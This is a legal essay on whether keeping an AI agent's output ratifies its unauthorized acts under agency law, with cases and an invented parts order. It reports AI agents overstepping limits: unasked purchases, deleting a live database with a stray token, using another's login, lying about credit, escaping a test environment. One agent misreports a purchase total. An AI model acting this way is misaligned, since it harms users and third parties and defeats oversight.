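# When keeping an AI agent's output ratifies its unauthorized actions

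## What ratification is, and when an AI agent raises the question

Ratification is a rule of agency law, the body of law that determines when one person's acts bind another. Normally, people are bound by what others do in their name only if they gave permission beforehand or gave outsiders good reason to think they had. Under ratification, if someone could have refused an act done for them but accepts it afterwards, the law treats the act as if they had authorized it from the start. Keeping what the act produced sometimes counts as acceptance, even if the person never says they accept it.

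The rule developed around human go-betweens such as brokers and attorneys. It is drawing new interest because people now give tasks to AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over several steps using tools, websites or accounts. These programs sometimes do things nobody permitted, and the user (the person or firm that set the program to work) then has to decide what to do with the results. As the law professors DeMott and Tan noted in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (2025), the legal definition of an agent does not necessarily fit everything that businesses call an agent, and some lawyers doubt that software can be a legal agent at all.

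### The people and the permissions

US courts often take their definitions of agency terms from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the core definitions. Agency arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the legal agent, shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. A third party is anyone else who deals with the legal agent or is harmed by the legal agent's actions.

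Actual authority is permission that the legal agent reasonably believes it has, based on what the principal has said or done. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes the legal agent has permission and can trace that belief to the principal's own words or conduct. Suppose a shop has let its manager order stock from a wholesaler for years and then privately tells her to stop. Her next order is outside her actual authority, but it still binds the shop because the wholesaler has good reason to think nothing has changed. She could not have bound the shop just by announcing that she had permission. DeMott and Tan write that an agent's own actions cannot create apparent authority unless the principal has, for example, made that agent its sole point of contact.

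Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, whether or not the liable party was at fault. In its most familiar form, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as fraud or trespass) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. An employee who pursues an independent course of conduct, with no intention of serving the employer, is acting outside that scope.

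Each of these rules looks at how things stood when the act took place. Ratification looks at what the principal did next.

### Elements and effect

Section 4.01 of the Restatement defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by ...", as quoted in an American Law Institute note on a federal appeals case. Once the principal affirms it, the act has the same effect as if a legal agent with actual authority had done it.

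The most practical breakdown of the rule is one written for jurors. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), a plaintiff has to prove that:

1. someone without authority purported to act on the defendant's behalf;
2. the defendant later learned of the unauthorized conduct and of all the material facts, meaning the facts that matter to a decision whether to accept it;
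3. the defendant then approved the conduct, in words or by behavior.

Under the first element, a business does not ratify a stranger's wrong merely by profiting from it. In the case behind the American Law Institute's note, a marketing company had sent an unlawful text-message advertisement, and the plaintiff argued that five other businesses had ratified it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the businesses could not ratify the company's act because it had not been acting as their agent.

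The formulas differ on the third element, and the difference could decide a case. California jurors may infer approval when a defendant voluntarily keeps the benefits after learning of the conduct. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for federal trials, requires "a conscious and affirmative decision to approve" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events. A firm that stored an unordered delivery and said nothing would prefer the federal wording, since it could argue that it never decided anything. Jurors apply the wording they are given, even though both instructions are probably meant to state the same doctrine.

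Once a plaintiff has proved all this, the ratification applies retroactively. A buyer who ratifies in June an unauthorized order placed in May owes the price under a contract that dates from May. The buyer can also sue on that contract if the goods are defective.

### Consent against fairness

Deborah DeMott of Duke University was the Reporter, or chief drafter, of the Restatement. In *Ratification* (2009), published three years after it, she called the doctrine useful in practice but "somewhat ragged from the perspective of theory". She attributes this to a trade-off between binding principals only to what they have really consented to and being fair to third parties, who thought they had a deal and now must wait for the principal to decide whether to ratify it.

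Because ratification rests partly on consent, courts ask what exactly the principal agreed to. A person can receive money because of an unauthorized act without having accepted the act. DeMott illustrates this with *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case. An attorney settled his client's car-accident claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client then claimed and kept $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that this ratified the settlement. The court would not find ratification without more facts, because nothing in the paperwork the client signed indicated that taking the fund's money would mean approving the settlement.

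Ratification can be unfair to the third party because it is retroactive. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option. Suppose an unauthorized agent agrees to buy steel at a fixed price. When the principal finds out, it can ratify the deal if the market price has risen and walk away if it has fallen. Meanwhile, the seller has turned down other buyers. Legal systems differ in how they limit this advantage. In the United States, the third party may withdraw at any time before ratification. English law gives no such right, on the theory that ratification takes effect from the date of the original agreement, before the attempt to withdraw. German law lets the third party demand an answer from the principal and treats two weeks of silence as a refusal.

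DeMott observes that in the US, third parties almost always invoke ratification, not principals who want to save a good bargain. It also matters more there for torts and other wrongs than for contracts. Someone injured by an agent argues that the employer ratified the agent's conduct and must pay damages, sometimes including punitive damages. So if ratification reaches an American court in a dispute over an AI agent, the person who raises it will most likely be a supplier or website owner who wants the user to pay. In most of the other legal systems DeMott surveys, England excepted, the doctrine seems to be confined to contract.

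### When there is anything left to ratify

A third party needs ratification only when neither actual nor apparent authority already binds the user. With AI agents, one or the other may quite often bind the user already, because users tend to give agents broad permissions.

The first question is whether the AI agent had actual authority. If a user tells an AI agent to buy whatever the workshop needs, an expensive order is probably an authorized order that the user regrets. Many disputes will be settled on this point and never reach ratification. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, describes an AI agent that books a connecting flight matching every stated preference but leaving one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user can argue that the instruction included an unspoken condition that the ticket be usable. Whether the user later accepted the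 ticket matters only if that argument succeeds.

Apparent authority then covers many purchases that were plainly outside the user's instruction. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) describes a user who asks an AI agent to find a shirt under $30 but not to buy it. The AI agent buys it anyway. Weeks earlier, the user had approved a standing connection to the retailer, so the retailer receives a valid access token, a piece of data that represents the user's permission, and ships the shirt. The retailer never sees the instruction not to buy, which stays within the AI agent provider's system. It has a strong case for apparent authority because its belief that the AI agent was authorized traces back to the user's approval of the connection.

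Payment rules often lead to the same result. In disputes between users and their banks, Goodwin's lawyers consider it largely settled that someone who gives their login or card details to another person, or to an AI agent, is generally responsible for the resulting payments, unless the user had already told the bank that the permission was over or the bank broke its own security procedures. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a credit card counts as unauthorized only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The official commentary adds that a cardholder who lends a card to someone who then overspends must pay, unless the cardholder had told the card issuer to stop honoring that person's use. The commentary was written with family members and coworkers in mind,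 so applying it to software is an inference, though a natural one.

That leaves a smaller set of cases in which ratification matters. In some, the third party knew of the limit, or had nothing from the user to rely on, only the AI agent's own assurances. In others, the AI agent wronged someone who never relied on its authority. Disputes between users and the companies that provide AI agents also remain open. Goodwin's lawyers expect common-law principles to fill the gap case by case, based on evidence of what the user said and what records exist.

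### The parts order

The rest of the discussion uses one invented case. A firm tells its AI agent to compare parts suppliers and to order up to $5,000 of parts. The AI agent orders $8,000 of parts from supplier S, after falsely telling S that the firm's credit is approved. It also takes prices for the comparison from the members-only site of another supplier, R, with a login it has no permission to use. The firm keeps the parts and the price comparison.

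The order exceeds the AI agent's permission by $3,000, so actual authority does not cover it. Whether S needs ratification depends on what the firm had shown S. If the firm had an account with S and had connected the AI agent to it, S could rely on apparent authority and would have little need for ratification. If instead S was a new supplier that had heard of the firm only through the AI agent, S could not rely on the claim about approved credit, because it came from the AI agent and not from the firm. S's best argument would then be that the firm ratified the order by keeping $8,000 of parts after learning what had happened.

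R, by contrast, made no contract with anyone and does not want one; it wants compensation for the use of the login. If a human employee had done this while working on the price comparison, R would probably have sued the employer under ordinary vicarious liability, since the employee was doing assigned work for the firm's benefit. But that rule covers employees, and an AI agent is not obviously one, so ratification is more attractive to R than it would be in a case about a person. R's ratification claim may also fail, however, if the reason software cannot be an employee also means that no one can ratify its acts.

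R also faces a difficulty with the first element. The AI agent told S whom it was buying for, but it may have said nothing about whom it was acting for when it logged in to R's site. California's instruction requires that the agent "purported to act on behalf of" the defendant. The Restatement, as DeMott explains, dropped the older requirement that the agent present itself as someone's agent, so a principal the third party knew nothing about can still ratify. English law keeps the requirement. R's claim could therefore depend on which rule the court adopts, even before the court considers what the firm knew.

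### A dozen eggs and a deleted database

Something close to the S half of the example has happened, on a small scale. In the Washington Post column *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking Operator, an early OpenAI agent that worked through its own web browser, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery accounts, where he had saved his credit cards. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then moved on to Instacart and bought a dozen for $13.19. Fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. OpenAI conceded that Operator had made a mistake and had fallen short of its safeguards, which should have made it ask before any purchase.

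The eggs were delivered, and Fowler doesn't mention a return or refund or say whether he ate them. Even if he did eat them, Instacart would have little need for ratification because, as in the shirt case, it had received an order from a logged-in customer with a saved card. The episode is more useful for what it shows about knowledge. Operator reported the purchase to Fowler but gave the total as $19.68. A user who relied on that report and kept the eggs would have accepted the transaction without knowing its price, which is a highly material fact. Fowler could correct the figure because his card company had alerted him and he went back over the checkout. Users who rely on the AI agent's own summary may have no such check.

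In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental companies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that the agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosted PocketOS's data, which removed the database in about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file, and that PocketOS had created the token only for managing web domains and did not know it could delete anything. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails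 fix that*, Abdelwahab agreed on the main point, writing that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that the token carried the widest access available.

Rental companies spent a Saturday without records of the customers at their counters. Railway later recovered the data, which undid the harm but gave PocketOS nothing new. The deletion left no output to keep, so nobody could infer consent from PocketOS keeping it. DeMott notes that ratification does not require a benefit, so Crane could still have ratified the deletion by expressly endorsing it, but he publicly repudiated it within a day.

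A plaintiff might still point to Crane's statement to ABC News that he would go on using AI every day, since California courts have said that failing to dismiss an employee after misconduct can be evidence of ratification. The analogy looks weak, given how loudly he had condemned the act itself. The rental companies would do better to rely on their contracts with PocketOS, or to argue that it had been careless with its tokens and backups. Ratification is of almost no use for losses like these, which leave the user with nothing to accept.

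As of early December 2026, no court is known to have applied ratification to a modern AI agent, either to impose liability or to refuse it. The nearest appellate decision, *Amazon v. Perplexity* of August 2026, concerned statutes against unauthorized computer access. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) reads the decision as making claims under those statutes harder to sustain when an AI agent works through the customer's own account and device. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, remarked that the 1986 federal statute was not designed for AI agents. The court left retailers free to enforce their terms of service and to sue in contract and tort, where a plaintiff might argue that the customer had ratified what the software did.

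## The view that an AI agent is a tool, so there is nothing to ratify

A user accused of ratifying an AI agent's act by keeping its output could answer that nobody else had acted. To ratify is to accept an act done by another, and many lawyers would not count a computer program as "another", just as they would not count a fax machine. On this view, what an AI agent does is either the user's own act, which already binds the user, or an accident, which nobody adopts by liking the result.

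DeMott, who drafted the Restatement, defends this view in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. She calls agentic AI "an instrumentality" that a developer creates and a user deploys, and argues that it is the legal agent of neither. Mik (2026), reviewing the article in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, agrees with most of it and concludes that the software's capacity to operate independently is legally irrelevant. According to the Restatement's official commentary, which dates from 2006, a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent. If it malfunctions, even in a way its designer and user never anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as if any other equipment had failed.

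### Why software fails the definition

DeMott's reasons, as Mik sets them out, come from the definition of agency. Agency is a continuing relationship between two persons who consent to it, and software has no legal capacity to consent. A legal agent also owes fiduciary duties, meaning she must put the principal's interests before her own. She is liable for losses she causes to the principal or outsiders, so she needs assets of her own. An AI agent has none, and it cannot appear in court, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes in *Agentic AI Part II*. In Mik's view, more capable software would not change this, because legal personhood comes from a legislature's decision and not from computing power.

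Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland reaches a similar conclusion from British, Australian and American law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), he regards "AI agent" as a technological label that is inaccurate as a legal description. However, one can reject legal personhood for software without accepting that it is only a tool. Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026) reports that Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also insist that liability must fall on people or organizations, but consider it simplistic to call AI systems "mere tools".

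The requirement that a legal agent be someone a court can hold liable matters a good deal when an act is unauthorized. If a human buyer exceeds her authority and her employer refuses the deal, the seller can usually sue the buyer, because by acting for the employer she implicitly promised that she had permission. If a court let the firm refuse the parts order as unauthorized, Supplier S could not recover its losses from the AI agent. The court would be applying the principal's freedom to refuse without the legal agent's liability, which illustrates DeMott's warning against "drawing selectively on agency law as an analogical resource".

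Treating an AI system as a legal agent could also give users a choice they should not have. DeMott's earlier article compared the power to ratify to an option, and a firm whose AI agents place thousands of orders might hold thousands of these options. It could keep the purchases that turned out cheap and disown others as unauthorized. If the AI agent is only a tool, the firm has no such choice, because it cannot disown an order by claiming that a tool, such as a keyboard, exceeded its authority.

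### Where Mik disagrees

DeMott leaves some room for agency doctrine. She suggests that apparent authority, and the related doctrine of apparent agency (where someone appears to be another's agent but is not), could supply "anchor points for liability" when a business presents a "non-person tool" to outsiders.

Mik doubts this, partly because it may be redundant. If the software is a tool, its user is responsible anyway. She also points out that apparent authority requires an outsider who believes that the agent has a separate principal behind it. A shopper who uses a bot on Amazon's website probably does not distinguish the bot from Amazon. The doctrine would fit even less well if the software worked out of sight or dealt with another AI agent. Mik is also wary of treating users as knowing whatever their AI agents "know".

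Her Amazon example concerns a company's bot on the company's own site, which differs from S's situation. If an AI agent emails S and says it is buying for the firm, S may well believe it is dealing with a representative. So DeMott's exception could survive in some cases, and a plaintiff might then ask for a similar exception for ratification. That would be harder to justify, because ratification depends on an act by someone other than the user, while apparent authority depends on what the user showed the outsider, and the user is a person whether or not the software is one.

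### Contracts without later acceptance

If users cannot ratify what software did, the law needs another way to bind them to the contracts the software makes. In the United States, the main one is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has enacted.

UETA's drafters did not use "electronic agent" to mean a legal agent. Section 2 defines the term as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action, or to respond to electronic records, without an individual's review. In their official comments, the drafters called an electronic agent a tool and wrote that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

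Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act. The drafters explained that a person's acts include the acts of that person's electronic agent, so that nobody can ascribe an order to a machine. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. These rules apply whether or not the user approved afterwards.

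S could therefore argue that the firm itself ordered $8,000 of parts when its software did. The $5,000 limit would be like a setting that failed, and the firm would owe the price whether it kept or returned the parts, unless contract law or UETA's separate section on errors excused it. Under ratification, a firm that had shown S nothing beforehand and promptly returned the parts would owe nothing. So in contract, the tool view is harsher on users than ratification, though not necessarily unfair to them. If S had known about the limit, ordinary contract law would probably protect the firm, because a seller cannot take advantage of an offer it knows is a mistake.

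The statute's drafters wrote that section 9 left existing rules of attribution unchanged, so a firm could still argue that an order placed against its instructions was not its act. The drafters also had preset programs in mind, though they foresaw that AI might one day let software act autonomously and left courts to adapt the definition if it did.

Some scholars justify the same result using contract law alone. In the legal scholar Toomey's version, two people agree to be bound by whatever a language model produces, and courts enforce that agreement. A law professor, writing in the newsletter profhoffman, replies that this works in easy cases but Toomey only assumes that every real case has this structure. The parts order lacks this structure if S and the firm had never dealt with each other, because they would have agreed on nothing in advance.

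The same post describes a hypothetical company whose procurement agent completes 12,000 transactions with hundreds of suppliers over a weekend. If some of those orders exceeded the agent's permission, simple attribution would still bind the company to all 12,000 before anyone came in on Monday. Under ratification, whether the unauthorized orders bound the company would depend on what it did next.

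### Air Canada, AB 316 and the FTC

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows how the tool view can help a customer. After a grandmother's death in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could book at full price and claim the discount afterwards. This was not Air Canada's policy, and the airline refused the claim. The entrepreneur Andrew D'Souza recounts in *Principals* (2026) that the tribunal took Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this submission "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the website and awarded about C$650 in damages.

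Ratification would not have helped Moffatt, the customer, because Air Canada had never accepted its chatbot's answer and had repudiated it. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, not merely because the chatbot belonged to it.

California has since barred this kind of defense by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, raise any other defense, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The barred defense may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one in practice, because a firm that cannot plead that its AI agent acted autonomously may plead that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

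AB 316 removes a defense but does not create a new ground for liability. If R, the supplier whose members-only site the AI agent entered, sued in California, the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had decided on its own to use the login. R would still have to prove that the firm committed a legal wrong.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, put the tool view more bluntly at a Reuters event in September 2026. *A view from DC*, an opinion column by Zweifel-Keegan, reports his argument that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of human control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was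 told.

Brinsa points out that no rule, statute or court decision supports these remarks. They also do not address software that does something nobody told it to do, which is the only case where ratification matters. PocketOS, the company that lost its database, had given its coding agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them using access it actually had. Ferguson also has not always thought that supplying a tool is enough for liability. In 2024, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake reviews. He argued that the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law.

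### The insurer's computer

Judges decided disputes over automated mistakes long before AI agents existed. One of the most useful cases here is the Tenth Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), an appeal from Kansas about a computer that reinstated a lapsed insurance policy.

Bockhorst's car insurance lapsed in August 1969 because he had not paid the premium. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he mailed a check for six months' premium to Richard Dame, State Farm's local agent, then went to see Dame and told him about the accident. Dame picked up the letter at about 1 p.m. and forwarded the check to State Farm's regional office in Missouri. He warned Bockhorst that the company might not reinstate the policy, but he did not tell the office about the accident or when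 he had received the payment.

On Monday, Dame reported the accident to a State Farm adjuster, who investigated it and phoned the claims superintendent at the regional office. Both men doubted that Bockhorst was covered. The superintendent told the head of the division handling the check that coverage was in question. Meanwhile, the division entered the payment into its computer without the missing facts, and the computer automatically issued a notice reinstating the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm mailed the reinstated policy on October 10. It did not tell Bockhorst until November 18 that his coverage could not have begun before 1 p.m. on the day of the accident. It later refunded his premium.

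State Farm asked a court to declare that it owed nothing. It argued that the policy was void because Bockhorst had known of the accident when he paid, and that in any case an "unimaginative" computer had reinstated the policy, so the company had not deliberately given up a right. The trial court ruled for Bockhorst, and the Tenth Circuit affirmed, reasoning that the policy was not void because Bockhorst had hidden nothing. Of the computer, Judge Murrah wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." State Farm conceded that the payment would never have gone into the computer if Dame had mentioned the accident, and the court attributed the reinstatement to errors by the company's own people.

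The court decided the case on waiver, which is the intentional surrender of a known right. It treated the computer's act as State Farm's own from the beginning, so it did not ask whether State Farm had ratified it. It still looked closely at what the company knew and when, because under Kansas law a party can waive a right only if it has all the facts. The court found that several employees senior to Dame had them by October 6, four days before the reinstated policy went out. State Farm objected that the division running the computer had found out too late to stop the process. The court answered that what one part of a company knows counts against the other parts.

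Treating the computer as a device thus settled who had acted, but not what the act meant. A court could likewise attribute the AI agent's $8,000 order to the firm. If the supplier then argued that the firm had waived an objection to the price or the credit terms, the court could still ask what the firm's employees knew. That question would be much like the knowledge element of ratification.

*Bockhorst* is a weaker precedent for an AI agent that breaks its instructions. The court reasoned that a computer operates only on the information and directions that people supply. That was true of State Farm's computer, which processed an incomplete entry as designed. But when an AI agent ignores a spending limit, the cause may not be anyone's failure to enter information.

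### Harm without fault

The tool view works best for contracts because contractual liability does not usually depend on fault. Once the order counts as the firm's, the firm owes the price. In tort law, by contrast, using a tool does not by itself make someone liable for all the harm it does. If a driver has maintained her car properly and its brakes fail without warning, she generally owes nothing to the person she hits, because she neither intended the collision nor drove carelessly.

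The tool view could therefore deprive R of a vicarious liability claim. R would probably have had that claim if a human buyer had used the login, however carefully the firm had supervised her. But if the software is only a tool, there is no employee whose wrong the firm must answer for, and R would have to show that the firm itself was at fault.

Wrongs that require intention are especially hard to fit into the view that an agent is a tool. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company, with no direct human instruction. A person who knowingly did this would be committing a crime, but lawyers at Alston & Bird (2026) consider the question more complex when an AI agent does it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown,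 made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee that autumn. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm regards the actions of AI agents as tied to their creators but does not think the hacking laws extend well to agents, because the main federal statute requires that a person intentionally access a computer.

Ratification might fill part of this gap. The firm never chose to use R's login, but once it learns that the AI agent used it, it can choose whether to keep the price comparison. R could argue that this choice is the human decision that was missing when the agent logged in.

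Other gaps would remain. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) places the liability gap especially among developers of AI models, who do not normally keep the parts or price lists that a user's AI agent obtains. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026), Seán Boddy and colleagues are concerned with AI agents whose principal is hidden or does not exist. Where no principal exists, nobody can ratify the agent's actions.

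Someone who holds the tool view can reply that R does not need ratification because it can sue for negligence. A firm that leaves passwords within its AI agent's reach may well have been careless, and in California it cannot defend itself by blaming the software's autonomy. If the firm took every reasonable precaution, the intrusion was an accident, and people do not ordinarily become liable for an accident by benefiting from it. The firm's later conduct could also be wrongful in itself. If R's prices were trade secrets, for example, the firm could be liable for using them once it knew how the AI agent had obtained them, even if R could not prove that the firm had ratified the login.

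This reply is more convincing in the case of a crashed delivery robot than in R's case. Many US courts restrict negligence claims when the only loss is financial, and R has lost at most some membership fees and the commercial value of its prices. A trade-secret claim might fail too if hundreds of R's members could see the same price list. R could then have no remedy even though the firm read the AI agent's report, understood where the prices came from and kept using them.

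## The view that users can ratify what an AI agent did

R's difficulty helps explain why some lawyers want ratification to cover AI agents. People at the firm decided to keep using R's prices, and a court can judge that decision without working out whether software can intend anything.

In S's case, too, liability would follow from what the firm's employees did once they knew about the order, such as fitting the parts into the firm's machines. This gives S some protection, because it can see that nobody sent the parts back even though it has no access to the $5,000 limit or anything else in the AI agent's instructions.

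Ratification would also let the firm keep a good bargain. Suppose the market price of the parts rises to $10,000 before delivery, and S tries to get out of the sale by pointing out that the AI agent had no permission to spend so much. If S has not already withdrawn, the firm could ratify the order and hold S to $8,000. Ratification adds less in the United States than this example suggests, because the firm could instead rely on UETA and treat the order as its own act. DeMott notes that the Restatements also let a principal use apparent authority against a third party, though very few reported cases apply the rule. In England, apparent authority works only against the principal, so a principal who wants to enforce an unauthorized contract has to ratify it. DeMott also notes that ratification can reassure "fourth parties" who need to know that a contract is enforceable, as a bank lending against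 the parts would.

### Who has made the case

*Artificial Agents*, a paper from about twenty years ago by Chopra, a Brooklyn College computer scientist, and White, an official at Britain's financial regulator, gives the fullest theory behind this view. It compares five ways of explaining contracts that software makes. Chopra and White point out that treating the software as a tool binds the operator (their word for the user) even to the software's mistakes, which is stricter than the rule for human agents. One alternative is to treat the software as a legal agent without making it a legal person. Their precedent is Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts on behalf of their masters. The software would have authority to make only those contracts it had the instructions, permission and means to make.

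On that approach, an operator could disclaim anything the software did outside its actual or apparent authority. Some of the software's acts would therefore not bind the user when they happen, which ratification requires and the tool view does not allow. Ratification would be a natural extension of the theory, but in the paper's discussion of contracts, Chopra and White stop at the power to disclaim. They do not address what follows there if the operator learns of an unauthorized act and keeps the goods.

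Chopra and White also expected the tool doctrine to survive for some time "on grounds of convenience and justice". Their later work goes further. A 2012 blog post about their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, published under the same title, reproduces the abstract of an article that recommends "a limited form of legal agency" for software. The book takes the argument as far as legal personhood.

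A more recent theory does not treat AI systems as persons. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) describe them as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law can attribute to the people who use them. The law firm Jones Walker quotes their summary: "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Their abstract lists agency, vicarious liability, electronic contracting and corporate attribution as doctrines that already allow such attribution. It does not mention ratification, although that doctrine would fit.

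Many other scholars compare AI agents with legal agents, but often for a different purpose. *AI agent agency* lists five works from 2019 to 2025 that use agency law to address AI agents whose behavior departs from what their users want. This problem concerns loyalty between user and software, and it can arise when no outsider is involved.

Practicing lawyers have mentioned ratification more than they have argued for it. Frankfurt Kurnit gives it two sentences, which predict that it "will also be relevant" and state the rule. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will*, an April 2026 article on intellectual property risks, says that AI agents might accept license terms or open restricted technical materials, and warns that even unauthorized acts may bind a company that later accepts them or does not challenge them. The article acknowledges that US courts have not settled whether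 conduct outside an AI agent's set limits binds the company, and that some acts cannot be ratified. It does not explain how software could meet the definition of an agent, so it is better evidence of lawyers' concerns than of the law.

Under sections 196 to 199 of India's Contract Act of 1872, a person may ratify or disown what someone else did on their behalf without authority. They can ratify by conduct, and ratifying one part of a transaction ratifies all of it. They cannot ratify if their knowledge of the facts is materially defective. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, applies these sections to an AI agent that buys shares without permission. She suggests that if the user knows about the purchase and benefits from it, a court could consider whether the user has ratified it.

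Patel, a law student at the University of Lucknow, does not recommend relying too heavily on ratification, because companies would not know whether a transaction was binding until the user accepted or rejected it. She would rather ask at the outset whether the purchase fell within the user's objective and commercially sensible limits. The wording of Section 196 is also a difficulty, because it covers acts that "one person" does on behalf of another, and Patel accepts that an AI agent is not a legal person in India.

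### Acting on someone's behalf

Even if software can be a legal agent, section 4.03 of the Restatement allows a person to ratify an act only if whoever did it was acting, or claimed to be acting, as an agent on that person's behalf. The Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), the case about the unlawful text-message advertisement, shows how important this condition can be.

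In December 2011, Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text offering him up to $5,000. The text came from AC Referral, one of thousands of "publishers" that Click Media paid for leads that turned into loans. Click Media had a contract with LeadPile, a company that bought and sold the details of potential customers, and LeadPile had contracts with three payday lenders. Kristensen sued the lenders, LeadPile and Click Media, arguing that they had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits while unreasonably failing to look into AC Referral's methods.

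The argument failed against the lenders and LeadPile because AC Referral had no contract with them and had never heard of them before the lawsuit, so it could not have been acting, or claiming to act, for them. Click Media could have ratified the texts because AC Referral was its agent, but Kristensen had no evidence that Click Media knew the texts were unlawful or had reason to investigate.

A user who gives an AI agent a task looks much more like Click Media than like the lenders. The firm in the parts order told its AI agent to compare suppliers, and the AI agent used R's login to do so. If software can act on anyone's behalf, the AI agent was acting on the firm's behalf.

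The answer would change if the AI agent had bought the comparison from a data broker, and the broker's own software had used the login to collect R's prices to sell to anyone who wanted them. The firm would still benefit from the login, but the broker would not have been acting for the firm when it collected the prices. *Kristensen* would then be a strong defense, even if the firm knew exactly where the prices had come from. AI agents that buy data and services from other AI agents could produce many chains like this, and R would probably have to pursue the company whose software used the login.

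### Sellers who do not know whom they are dealing with

Under some versions of the rule, it matters how an AI agent presents itself to outsiders. An AI agent that emails S and says it is software buying parts for the firm clearly purports to act for the firm. The same is true if it says it is buying for a client but does not name the client. Lawyers call such a client an unidentified principal, and English law does not bar an unidentified principal from ratifying.

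If the AI agent orders through the firm's own account, the order looks as though the firm placed it directly. The seller does not know that anyone else was involved, so nobody has purported to act for the firm. This is an obstacle to ratification only under a rule like California's, which requires the agent to purport to act for someone. Even then, it may rarely matter for orders, because the seller can usually rely on the apparent authority that the account creates.

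The hardest case is an AI agent that poses as a human customer buying for himself. S then has no notice that there is a principal, so the firm is, in legal terms, an undisclosed principal. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026) reports a dispute over similar concealment, in which Amazon complains that Perplexity failed to disclose when its AI agent, Comet, was shopping on a human's behalf. But Comet worked through customers' own Amazon accounts, so Amazon could at least tell which customer the order was for.

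The leading English case against ratification by an undisclosed principal is *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant*, decided by the House of Lords in 1901. Roberts, a corn merchant, had permission to buy wheat jointly for himself and Keighley, Maxsted within a price limit. He bought from Durant above the limit and in his own name, though he privately intended the purchase for both of them. Keighley, Maxsted approved the deal the next day but then refused to take the wheat. Durant sued the firm and lost, because Roberts had never told him he was buying for anyone else. The rule protected the principal from the seller in this case, but it also stops a principal from suing a third party, which is the effect Patel cites.

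The Restatement's drafters chose the opposite rule because, as DeMott explains, they thought an undisclosed principal should be free to choose whether to ratify. Ratification does leave the seller in a contract with someone unexpected, but the common law has long accepted that result when an agent has full permission and does not mention the principal.

The Restatement's rule looks better suited to AI agents, because the English rule relies on the seller being able to sue the human agent. Durant could not sue Keighley, Maxsted, but he still had a contract with Roberts, who had bought in his own name. If an AI agent poses as a customer who does not exist, the seller has no such person to sue. An English court would then have a strong reason to treat the order as the user's own act and ignore ratification.

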